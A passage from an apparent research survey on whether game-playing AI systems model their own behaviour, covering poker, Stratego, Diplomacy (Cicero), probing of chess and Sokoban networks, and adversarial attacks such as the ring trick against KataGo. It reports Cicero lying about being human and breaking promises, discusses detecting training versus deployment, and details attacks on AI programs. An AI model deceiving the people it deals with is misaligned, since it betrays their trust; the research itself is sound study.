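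Each player, including Pluribus, kept the same alias throughout the main experiment so that the others could track that player's tendencies. Pluribus used a fixed strategy and did not track the professionals' tendencies.

### Stratego and the value of staying hidden

A Texas hold'em player can hold 1,326 different pairs of cards. In Stratego, a board game in which each side tries to capture the other's flag, a player can secretly arrange their 40 pieces in more than 10³³ ways. No program can go through all of these arrangements as Pluribus goes through its possible hands.

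DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat and colleagues describe, does no search and keeps no explicit model of its opponent. It learns one policy by self-play. Ordinary self-play tends to go round in circles in such games, as one copy learns Rock, the next Paper and the next Scissors. DeepNash's training damps the cycle by changing the reward for an action *a* from *r* to

*r* − η log( π(*a*) / π_ref(*a*) ),

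plus a matching term for the opponent. Here π is the current policy, π_ref is a reference policy and η sets the strength of the effect. An action that the program now chooses more often than the reference policy did becomes less rewarding, so the policy settles down. The settled policy then becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In small games this sequence provably converges to an equilibrium.

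DeepNash's input includes what the opponent could know about its pieces, such as which have moved and which have been revealed in battle, and its value function takes this into account. In one game DeepNash had lost two strong pieces, but its opponent had identified none of the rest. The network gave the position a value of 0.403, or about a 70 per cent chance of winning, and DeepNash went on to win. In another game it chased a strong piece with a weak, unidentified Scout, as if the Scout were its strongest piece. The opponent attacked the Scout with the Spy, the only piece that can win by attacking the strongest one, and lost the Spy.

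DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on the Gravon website in 2022, which put it among the site's top three players, and at least 97 per cent of its games against eight other programs. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Gravon result overstates its strength. Most strong players had left the site by then, and DeepNash's opponents did not know they were playing a program whose weaknesses they could safely exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including to most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

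Sokota and colleagues built a stronger program, Ataraxos, for less than $8,000 in computing, compared with an estimated $3 million or more for DeepNash. Ataraxos won 15 games, drew four and lost one against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. He had three weeks for the match and knew that the program would not adapt to him. Visitors to the 2025 world championship then played it 40 times and won twice.

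Ataraxos searches before each move. A *belief network* generates likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces. The program tries candidate moves against these guesses, using its own policy to play both sides, and shifts its move probabilities towards those that worked. Its input also includes 12 grids that estimate how likely each of its own pieces is to be a Scout, a Bomb and so on from the opponent's point of view. The estimate is crude because it assumes that Ataraxos arranged and moved its pieces at random.

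The program uses its model of its own behaviour as its model of everyone else's. This works only if the search does not rely on that model too heavily. Sokota and colleagues tested this by removing the penalty that keeps the searched move close to the original policy. The program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it achieved without search. They attribute the drop to moves that exploited quirks in the program's own policy, which other opponents do not share.

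Programs have since beaten top players at other hidden-information games. Fog of War chess uses ordinary chess pieces but hides parts of the board. In *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2025) stress that it requires reasoning about the opponent's knowledge and about signalling, as well as the calculation needed in ordinary chess. Their program, Obscuro, beat the world's best player. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used only wins and losses to train a network to play a real-time strategy game with hidden information. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

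In a game with hidden information, the value of a move depends on what the player would have done with other cards or pieces. Pluribus calculates this explicitly while it plays, but DeepNash and the Generals.io program show that this is not necessary. Self-play can train a network to balance its moves, because copies whose moves reveal their pieces lose. DeepNash's network is given its actual pieces, not others it might have had, and outputs probabilities only for its actual moves.

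### Cicero says what it intends to do

The guarantee behind all of these programs does not hold in Diplomacy. Seven players command the armies and fleets of European powers before the First World War and compete for 34 supply centres. Before each turn they exchange private messages, then all submit their orders at the same time. Agreements are not binding, but a player can rarely advance without another's support, so success depends on what potential allies expect. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did poorly with several human players, even without messages, because its style of play did not match theirs.

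Their program, Meta's Cicero, joins a planner to a language model. Meta trained the language model on internet text and then on nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. For each turn, the planner predicts the orders of every other player, then chooses the action *a* that maximises

*u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*).

The first term is the expected value of *a* against the predicted orders, and τ(*a*) is the probability that a human in Cicero's seat would play *a* after the same conversations. The weight λ is 0.003. If humans would play one action half the time and another 1 per cent of the time, the more common action gets an advantage of 0.003 × log 50, or about 0.012 on the scale of *u*. The second term therefore does little to make Cicero act as its messages suggested. The conversations influence its orders mainly through the first term, because the planner uses them to predict what the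 other players will do.

The language model receives Cicero's planned orders, which Bakhtin and colleagues call *intents*, along with the orders Cicero is trying to get its partner to give. If Cicero plans to move into Bulgaria with Austria's help, the language model might ask Austria for support there. The planner revises the intents after every message. In one game, Cicero, playing France, offered England a truce. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85 per cent chance that England's fleet would withdraw, and pulled back its own. When the researchers substituted a hostile reply, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90 per cent probability and attacked first.

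Cicero also keeps track of who knows what. It predicts each player's orders from its own conversation with that player, so if it arranges an attack with one neighbour, its prediction for the victim doesn't take the arrangement into account. Before sending a message, it estimates how the message would change the other players' orders, and it discards messages that would hurt its own plan. *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) describes another filter, which favours messages that strengthen the partner's belief that Cicero will do what it intends.

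A further set of filters gives Cicero a limited model of its own reliability. Bakhtin and colleagues trained 16 classifiers to recognise mistakes that language models tend to make, and together they caught 83 per cent of nonsensical messages in a small test. The filters check Cicero's messages, not the soundness of its strategy.

Meta entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. The league split each game's points among the players in proportion to the square of the number of supply centres each held. Over 40 games Cicero averaged 25.8 per cent of the points, compared with 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who played more than one game.

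Cicero won at Diplomacy more through tactics than through negotiation. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reports 180 games between copies of Cicero in which three of the seven players could send messages. The most useful form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8. In two dozen further games with people, Cicero won nearly every time but was less persuasive than the human players. Its wins are therefore weak evidence about how much self-knowledge a first-rate negotiator needs.

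### Intentions without situational awareness

Cicero represents its intentions as a list of orders, such as "army in Vienna moves to Bohemia", and the messages it sends and the orders it submits depend on this list. The list is a model of Cicero's own behaviour, but it would look the same if a person had chosen the orders. The language model also receives the conversation, the game's state and settings, and a skill rating for the player whose message it is writing. Meta always set the rating to the top level so that the model would imitate strong players. None of these inputs indicates that Cicero is a program, how Meta trained it or who can switch it off.

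In Diplomacy, unlike in chess, some of this information could affect the result. In earlier experiments without messages, Brown, Dinan and colleagues found that some players tried to work out which power was the AI so that they could attack it. Partly for this reason, Meta did not tell the league's players that they faced a program. A version of Cicero given the information that it was a program, and how people treat programs, might have benefited from hiding what it was. The real Cicero had no such information in its input and was trained to write on messages between people. When Wongkamjan and colleagues later asked players to look for the AI, they could reliably identify it, but it still won.

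Cicero once explained an absence by telling another player that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. *AI Deception* (2023) calls this a bald-faced lie that may have increased the player's trust in Cicero as a human. The message was false, but a system trained to write what human players write would produce such an excuse without knowing that it had something to hide. Cicero may have absorbed facts about AI systems from internet text. However, situational awareness, as Berglund and colleagues define it, also requires a system to apply such facts to itself, and an excuse that fits only a person is no evidence that Cicero did so.

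*AI Deception* also documents promises that Cicero broke and argues that Cicero never meant to keep some of them. Bakhtin and colleagues had tried to make Cicero largely honest by tying its messages to its real plans, but the planner sets only the current turn's orders. For later turns, the language model receives the output of a model that imitates humans. Cicero's detailed model of its own behaviour therefore covers only the current turn, and a promise about next year does not commit the planner to anything.

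### Reputation

The programs' models of themselves grow as the games become more social, but only in some respects:

| Program | What it calculates about its own behaviour | What it represents of others' view of it |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Likely moves in positions it searches | Nothing |
| Pluribus | Its play with every hand it could hold | How likely its bets make each hand |
| DeepNash | Probabilities of its real moves | What its opponent could know about its pieces |
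| Ataraxos | Likely moves in simulated continuations | A rough probability for the identity of each piece |
| Cicero | Its orders for the current turn | What it has told each player, and how a new message would affect that player's orders |

None of these programs represents its own reputation, meaning what others expect of it because of its past behavior. In two-player poker and Stratego, a balanced strategy makes this unnecessary, since even an opponent who has studied it for weeks cannot profit. Balance gives no such protection in Diplomacy, where players choose allies partly by who has kept promises to them. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero did not model how its messages might affect its relationships over the course of a game. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) consider learning an unsolved problem in such settings,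 where interests partly conflict and trust matters. They argue that an agent there has reason to predict itself as others predict it.

More recent Diplomacy players keep some record of relationships. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training. After every round of negotiation, the software rates relations with each power from −2 for an enemy to +2 for an ally. OpenAI's o3 usually built a large army while staying on good terms with the other players. But such models can often recognise themselves as AI systems, so their success does not show that a player can manage its reputation without situational awareness.

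## What experiments find inside trained game-playing networks

The argument so far that game programs lack situational awareness rests on the inputs their networks receive and on what training rewards. But training also produces abilities that nobody designed. AlphaZero's network, for example, learned to detect threats of checkmate without being told what one is. It could in principle have learned facts about itself too. A design without a self-model therefore doesn't prove that the trained network lacks one, so researchers have looked inside trained networks.

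Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, from the numbers in the layer before. *Probing* means training a small separate model to predict a particular fact about the position from the activations. If the probe also works on new positions, the activations contain that fact, or something closely correlated with it, in a form the small model can read. *Activation patching* copies some activations from a run on a slightly altered position into a run on the original one. If the output changes a lot, the network was using the information stored there. *Ablation* removes one component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero, and measures how the output changes.

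### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in a network trained without human games. They took some concepts from the code that an older version of Stockfish used to evaluate positions and wrote 116 more themselves.

Suppose that the concept is whether the player to move can capture the opponent's queen. The researchers collected positions from human games, half of which allowed the capture, and recorded the 16,384 activations *z* of one layer for each position. They then looked for weights *w* and a constant *b* such that

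σ(*w* · *z* + *b*)

is close to 1 when the capture is possible and close to 0 when it isn't. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitting procedure also pushes most of the weights to zero, which keeps the probe simple. A powerful probe might work out the answer for itself, and its success would then say little about the network. As a further check, McGrath and colleagues trained probes directly on the network's input. Where a layer's probe did better than the input's probe, the network had done some of the work of computing the concept.

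For concepts that come in degrees, such as Stockfish's overall score for a position, they measured success by

*r*² = 1 − Σ(*c* − *ĉ*)² / Σ(*c* − *c̄*)²,

where *c* is the true value, *ĉ* the probe's prediction and *c̄* the average value. A perfect probe gets 1, and a probe that always predicts the average gets 0. For Stockfish's score, *r*² rose above 0.75 after ten layers, once training had reached 64,000 of its million steps. Another probe detected whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and its accuracy rose from layer to layer. McGrath and colleagues took this as evidence that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, before any search.

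Many of the concepts that the probes failed to detect involved pawns. AlphaZero may still represent these concepts. There are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so information about them may be spread over more activations than a probe with few nonzero weights can use.

These probes could find only concepts that somebody had already defined. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts without names. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rated lower, and looked for a direction *v* in the activations for which

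*v* · *z*(preferred line) ≥ *v* · *z*(rejected line)

at every step. Such a direction might stand for something AlphaZero was trying to bring about. Most candidates were useless. The researchers kept a candidate only if an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of them. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the rest because the concepts did not seem specific enough to AlphaZero's games.

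Four grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 |

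Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. The fourth player solved just one more puzzle, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty may have varied, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke Black into attacking it with a pawn, then retreated it to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to e3 but, after seeing AlphaZero's line, agreed that the pawn move would weaken Black.

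AlphaZero could only play moves, not explain this idea, so the grandmaster had to infer it from examples. The experiment is good evidence that a game network can contain knowledge its makers did not anticipate. However, the method picks out only concepts that distinguish better lines of play from worse ones, so it would not have found information about DeepMind if the network somehow contained any.

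### Moves the network has yet to make

AlphaZero's prior predicts which move the program's search will choose in the current position. Some networks also represent moves further ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the policy network of Leela Chess Zero with search switched off. The network is still rated above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

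The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move and kept the 22,500 that Leela's network solves but a smaller version doesn't. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black takes it with a pawn, and White checkmates with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on information about h4.

Patching confirmed this across the puzzles. When Jenner and colleagues altered the activations on the square of the third move (White's second, in this example), the log odds of the correct first move fell by an average of 1.88, enough to turn a probability of 50 per cent into 13 per cent. Altering the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the square where the altered position differed, lowered the log odds by an average of only 0.55. They also found a component that carries information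 from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million numbers of the same type, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92 per cent accuracy.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested the same network on longer lines. Cruz used the earlier set of about 22,000 puzzles for lines of three and five moves, and 2,200 new puzzles for lines of seven. The probe was less accurate for later moves. Its accuracy on the seventh move, the player's fourth, was low but still higher than that of a probe of a random network. Another 609 puzzles offered two roughly equal lines. Disturbing the activations on the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect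 if it was comparing the two. Cruz does not claim to settle whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

These results do not prove that Leela has a model of its own behaviour. The third, fifth and seventh moves are ones that Leela itself would make, but in puzzles that Leela solves, they are also the best moves. A network that represented only "the best move here" would pass all of these tests.

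Studies of self-knowledge in language models have a similar problem, because a model can describe itself fairly accurately using only general knowledge of such models. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) addresses this by training each model to predict how much its own answers depend on whether agreeing means answering "yes" or "no", a habit that varies between models. An equivalent chess experiment would test whether a network's activations predict its choices in positions where equally strong networks disagree.

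The evidence is more direct in Sokoban, a puzzle in which a figure pushes boxes onto targets. The figure cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network whose designers gave it neither a world model nor a search procedure. They trained probes to read from the network, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. The training labels came from what the agent later did, not from the best solution.

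The researchers then changed the agent's plan by altering the network's activations. In levels with a short and a long route, they added the probe's signal for "never enter" to the squares of the short route, along with a signal for entering the long route. With this change in the network's third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 27.8 per cent when they used signals from random probes. A similar experiment on where the agent pushed a box succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time, compared with 4.1 per cent. The change may have worked partly by making the short route look blocked. Either way, the network predicts its own later actions and uses those predictions to choose its next one. The predictions are therefore a model of its own behaviour, which it learned without a designer building it in.

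Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that a Sokoban network extends its plan forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so another path can replace it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that such a network makes fewer short-sighted mistakes when given extra time to compute before its first move.

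Bush and colleagues also show that the network forms plans in levels that do not contain the agent's figure. These plans specify which way boxes should go and which squares to enter, and apparently do not require a figure on the board to carry them out. A system can evidently predict its own actions in great detail with only a very limited notion of itself as the one acting.

### Solutions that the network finds and discards

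A network that can look ahead may still not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated Leela's move probabilities after every layer by passing that layer's activations through the part of the network that normally produces the final probabilities. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output ranked another move first. In 45.6 per cent of these puzzles, the winning line ended in checkmate.

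Leela still looked ahead in these puzzles. The researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests and found similar but somewhat weaker effects. They had also kept only puzzles in which Leela gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier moves of the winning line had been played. So Leela could have completed the win if it had made the first move.

The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers are biased towards safe play, which helps in most games but not when a sacrifice wins. To test this, they changed the activations of a late layer to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's choice of move. This recovered the correct answer in 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles,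 it gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129. The change also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, so it does more than stop late layers from overriding earlier ones. The results are still strong evidence that a bias towards safe play contributes to the mistakes.

In 97.0 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles, Leela's value output gave the player a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the network's top-ranked move. Getting these two values requires running the network again on the position that follows each move. The network does not have them when it produces its move probabilities for the original position, so the result does not show a conflict between its outputs within a single run.

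The late layers receive the results of the earlier ones, including information about the winning line. But the network shows no sign of modeling how reliable its own results are, for example by representing that it has found a forced checkmate or that its late layers tend to reject sound sacrifices. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' experiment sometimes made a similar mistake, mentioning AlphaZero's move in their written comments but choosing another. They could say that they had considered the move, whereas researchers needed access to Leela's activations to find out that it had.

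Leela plays as well as it does because the complete program also runs a search, which checks the network's suggestions and, with enough time, finds most of the discarded solutions. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training on these puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average, so training on these positions would have pushed the network towards the right answer. Removing the last layer would be a bad remedy, because in a tournament between versions that took their moves from different layers, the version that stopped one layer early was about 600 rating points weaker than the full network.

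MuZero's search is a less dependable check because it tries out moves in a model that the program has learned. He and colleagues measured how far that model can be trusted. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. For a sequence of *h* actions, they calculated the error

| Σ γᵏ*r*ₖ − Σ γᵏ*u*ₖ |, with *k* running from 0 to *h* − 1,

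where *r* is the reward that the real environment gives at each step, *u* is the reward that the model predicts, and γ, a number below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

They computed this for every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also poor at evaluating the policies the same agents learned later. This limits how much planning can improve an agent, since a search won't find a better policy if the model underestimates its value. Even for the agent's current policy, the error grew with the number of steps.

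MuZero's model of its environment is most accurate for the things MuZero tends to do. None of the model's three functions is trained to estimate where the model becomes inaccurate. He et al. point out that the policy prior provides some protection, because it keeps the search close to actions the agent usually takes, where the model's predictions are better. They describe this as an indirect way of taking the model's uncertainty into account. However, the prior is a crude substitute for a reliability estimate, because a low prior can mean either that earlier searches found an action to be bad or that the agent has hardly tried it.

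### Why probes cannot settle whether a fact is absent

These experiments found models of the agent's own behaviour, but no explicit model of its reliability. None tested for situational awareness. A search of research preprints found no study that probed a game network for facts about its training, its makers or its identity. Such a study may exist, but it would be hard to design with the usual methods.

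A probe can detect only what researchers train it to detect, and its score can mislead. McGrath and colleagues note that no value of *r*² separates concepts that are present from those that are absent. A score may be low because the probe was too simple, or high because the probe picked up something that often accompanies the concept. Other ways of reading a network are also limited in what they can reveal. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) trains MuZero with a decoder that turns its hidden states back into boards or screen images. Even a perfect decoder can reveal only what a board or screen can show.

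Facts about the system's identity pose a further problem for probing because they never change. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function of the network's input, and a probe learns it by comparing inputs that have different values. "DeepMind trained this network" has the value 1 for every position, so a probe with all its weights set to zero and a constant output of 1 would always be right. In the formula for *r*², each *c* equals the average *c̄*, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. Comparing networks from different developers would not help much. Their activations differ because their weights do, so a classifier could probably tell them apart even if neither network represented who had made it.

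For facts that vary between games, there is a better argument than a failed probe. Let *X* be whether a match is on television, *Z*₀ the network's input and *Z* the activations of any layer. A theorem known as the *data processing inequality* states that

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*₀),

where *I*, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A network with fixed weights can rearrange or lose the information in its input but cannot add to it. If the recent board positions reveal nothing about television, then neither does any layer of the network. The argument covers the opponent's name, the time on the clock and the people in the room, as long as they leave no trace in the moves.

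It is harder to test whether a network represents that a game is part of training, because its input may contain traces of this. AlphaZero explores at random during training, so the eight positions its network receives could reflect odd moves that it would rarely play in a match. A probe might use these to tell training games from match games better than chance. That would not show that the network represents training, since it might only encode that someone has just played a strange move. To show that it represents training, researchers would have to change the relevant activations, as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban, and find a change in play that makes sense only if the network was distinguishing training from real use.

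These methods can detect the influence of a fact about the player when designers supply it as an input. Maia-3, a chess network that imitates human players, receives a skill rating along with the position. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, raised the rating from 700 to 2,500 without changing any weights and ablated each of the network's 128 attention heads, the components that move information between squares. At higher ratings, the heads that mattered most for a move were deeper in the network. For moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, their average depth increased by 0.88 layers in the eight-layer network. The rating changes how the network computes its move, much as the search-budget label changes KataGo's style, but it describes the human player Maia-3 is supposed to imitate rather than the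 network itself.

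## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

Leela's search usually recovers the winning moves that its network finds and then discards, but some mistakes in Go survive even a very long search. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers began attacking it, yet it loses nearly every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat, if that opponent was trained specifically against it. These results are probably the most direct evidence of what a game program loses by having no good estimate of where its own judgement fails.

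### An attacker trained against one victim

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a finished KataGo network whose weights were frozen. The attacking program could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It started with random moves and first played against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it began to win.

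AlphaZero's search treats every opponent as a copy of AlphaZero, but the attacker's search runs KataGo's network on KataGo's turns, so it plans against the moves KataGo is likely to make. KataGo's own prior predicts the same moves, but the attacker's training rewarded it for finding out which of them lose.

The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo used little or no search. Wang and colleagues blocked it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a much more serious weakness.

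### How the ring trick works

Connected stones of one colour stand or fall together in Go. They stay on the board as long as at least one empty point touches them, and when the opponent fills the last such point, the whole group comes off. The trick uses this rule in four steps:

1. The attacker places a small group of stones where KataGo can surround it.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
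3. The attacker surrounds the ring from outside, so the ring now has enemy stones on both sides and is running out of empty points.
4. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, but plays elsewhere. The attacker fills the ring's last empty point and removes all of it, which decides the game.

*Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' project page, notes that KataGo usually has many chances to make the capture that would save its stones. A human amateur easily sees the danger.

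KataGo is much stronger than any human when it runs 4,096 simulations per move, but at that setting it lost 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games to this attacker. More search helped, but the attacker still won 82 per cent of 50 games when KataGo ran a million simulations per move and 72 per cent of another 50 when it ran 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. The attacker ran only 600 simulations per move, and its training used about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's.

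These results give a lower limit for KataGo's *exploitability*, which measures how much better its worst possible opponent does than perfect play would guarantee. Let π be KataGo's strategy, σ the opponent's, and *u*(σ, π) the opponent's average result, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Then

exploitability of π = max over σ of *u*(σ, π) − *v*,

where *v* is the opponent's average result when both sides play perfectly. If the players draw colours at random, *v* is 0. An attacker that wins 97.3 per cent of its games averages 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 simulations is therefore at least 0.946, and the maximum is 1.

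People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and then played without help from a computer. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

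In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalls that somebody first noticed the problem with rings around 2020 or 2021. Lightvector also recalls testing other Go programs at the time and finding that they shared it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used the weakness to win games before their attacker did.

### Defences from 2022 to 2026

In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08 per cent of its training games to start from positions in which an attacker is setting up a ring, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further against a May 2023 version of the defended network, and it then won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations.

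In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked newer KataGo networks and tried two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The second replaced KataGo's *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often attackers beat each version.

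| Victim | Attacker | Victim's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| | | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack with a larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
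| | | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 4,096 | 59% |
| | | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The higher figures for May 2024 than for December 2023 don't show that KataGo got worse, because the attackers were different.

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, apparently because it expects to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had looked lost survives. The network's input marks the moves that this rule forbids, so KataGo has the relevant information but fails to use it. Longer searches protect against this attack fairly well.

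The nine rounds of training come closest to having a program study its own weaknesses. After each round, KataGo won most games against the attackers it had already met, as long as it searched at least a little. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing used for the defended program, then won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence also somewhat weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the undefended network from 2022 won 66 per cent of its games against the defended one.

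No published test since then appears to show a Go program that withstands a freshly trained attacker. In August 2026, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives*, who said players still look for positions that KataGo misreads so that it can train on them. The people around KataGo therefore keep a record of its weaknesses, but that record is outside the program. A player facing KataGo in a match can use it, while KataGo can use only what its latest round of training has built into its weights.

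### Did KataGo misread the board or misjudge itself?

In a typical lost game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the end, often until one move before it loses the ring. One explanation is that KataGo has no effective model of its own reliability, at least for these positions, and so cannot detect that its forecast is unreliable. Another is that it misreads rings, and that a self-model would not correct this error.

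Wang and colleagues' study of KataGo's activations favours the explanation that the network misreads rings. They compared a position containing a closed ring with an otherwise identical position in which one stone broke the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 they differed sharply in a few *channels*, sets of numbers that cover the whole board. The researchers then ran the closed-ring position through a network that had trained on ring positions. Its activations differed from the original network's in the same channels, and in much the same way as when the ring was broken. Training therefore seems to have altered a particular calculation about rings.

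This comparison does not prove that those channels cause the blunder, but activation patching between the two positions could test whether they do. Wang and colleagues present the channels as a lead for further work.

The amateurs who beat the attacker are further evidence that the programs misread the board. These amateurs could see that the ring was in trouble and capture the stones inside it, without needing to know where their own judgement was weak. Tseng and colleagues call a program *human-robust* if an ordinarily skilled person could never, at any point in a game, take over some of its decisions and consistently and intentionally get a much better result. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can answer these attacks correctly virtually every time.

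The cause of the misreading is less clear. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge groups from local patterns, a method that fails on large rings. The vision transformer isn't restricted to local patterns and still lost, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself is unlikely to explore positions that neither copy tries to reach.

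KataGo's search also models the attacker as a copy of KataGo, which may explain why searching helps so little. If the network misjudges the ring, the simulated attacker will tend to overlook the capture too. Wang and colleagues describe search as a form of self-reflection, but here the search relies on the same network whose judgement it is supposed to check.

A model of its own reliability could help KataGo here even if it didn't correct the misreading. Since the attacker plays badly everywhere else, KataGo is usually far ahead and could safely use a move or two to capture the stones inside a ring that it might be misjudging. To do this, it would need a signal that its forecast was suspect. The activations in layer 26 differ between closed and broken rings, so the network might contain such a signal.

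However, the failure of earlier defences suggests that attackers would soon find a way around such a signal. A designer could use KataGo's losses to known attackers to train it to flag positions it tends to misjudge. A new attacker could then search for positions that KataGo misjudges but does not flag. Tseng and colleagues found it easy to defend against any fixed attack, but each defence failed against an attacker that could adapt to it. Neither research team tested how much a better estimate of KataGo's own errors would help, so this remains unknown.

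### What a person does after losing

The case for giving KataGo a model of its own reliability is stronger over a series of games than within one. KataGo loses the hundredth game to the ring trick in the same way as the first. A person who kept losing games she was sure of winning would soon suspect her judgement, even if she could not tell what was wrong with it.

She could reach that conclusion quickly. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her opponent has found a hole in her play. Of the games she is 99 per cent sure of winning, she loses 97 per cent if the opponent has found one and 1 per cent otherwise. Each such loss multiplies the odds of a hole by 0.97 / 0.01 = 97, so the probability rises to about 9 per cent after one loss and about 90 per cent after two.

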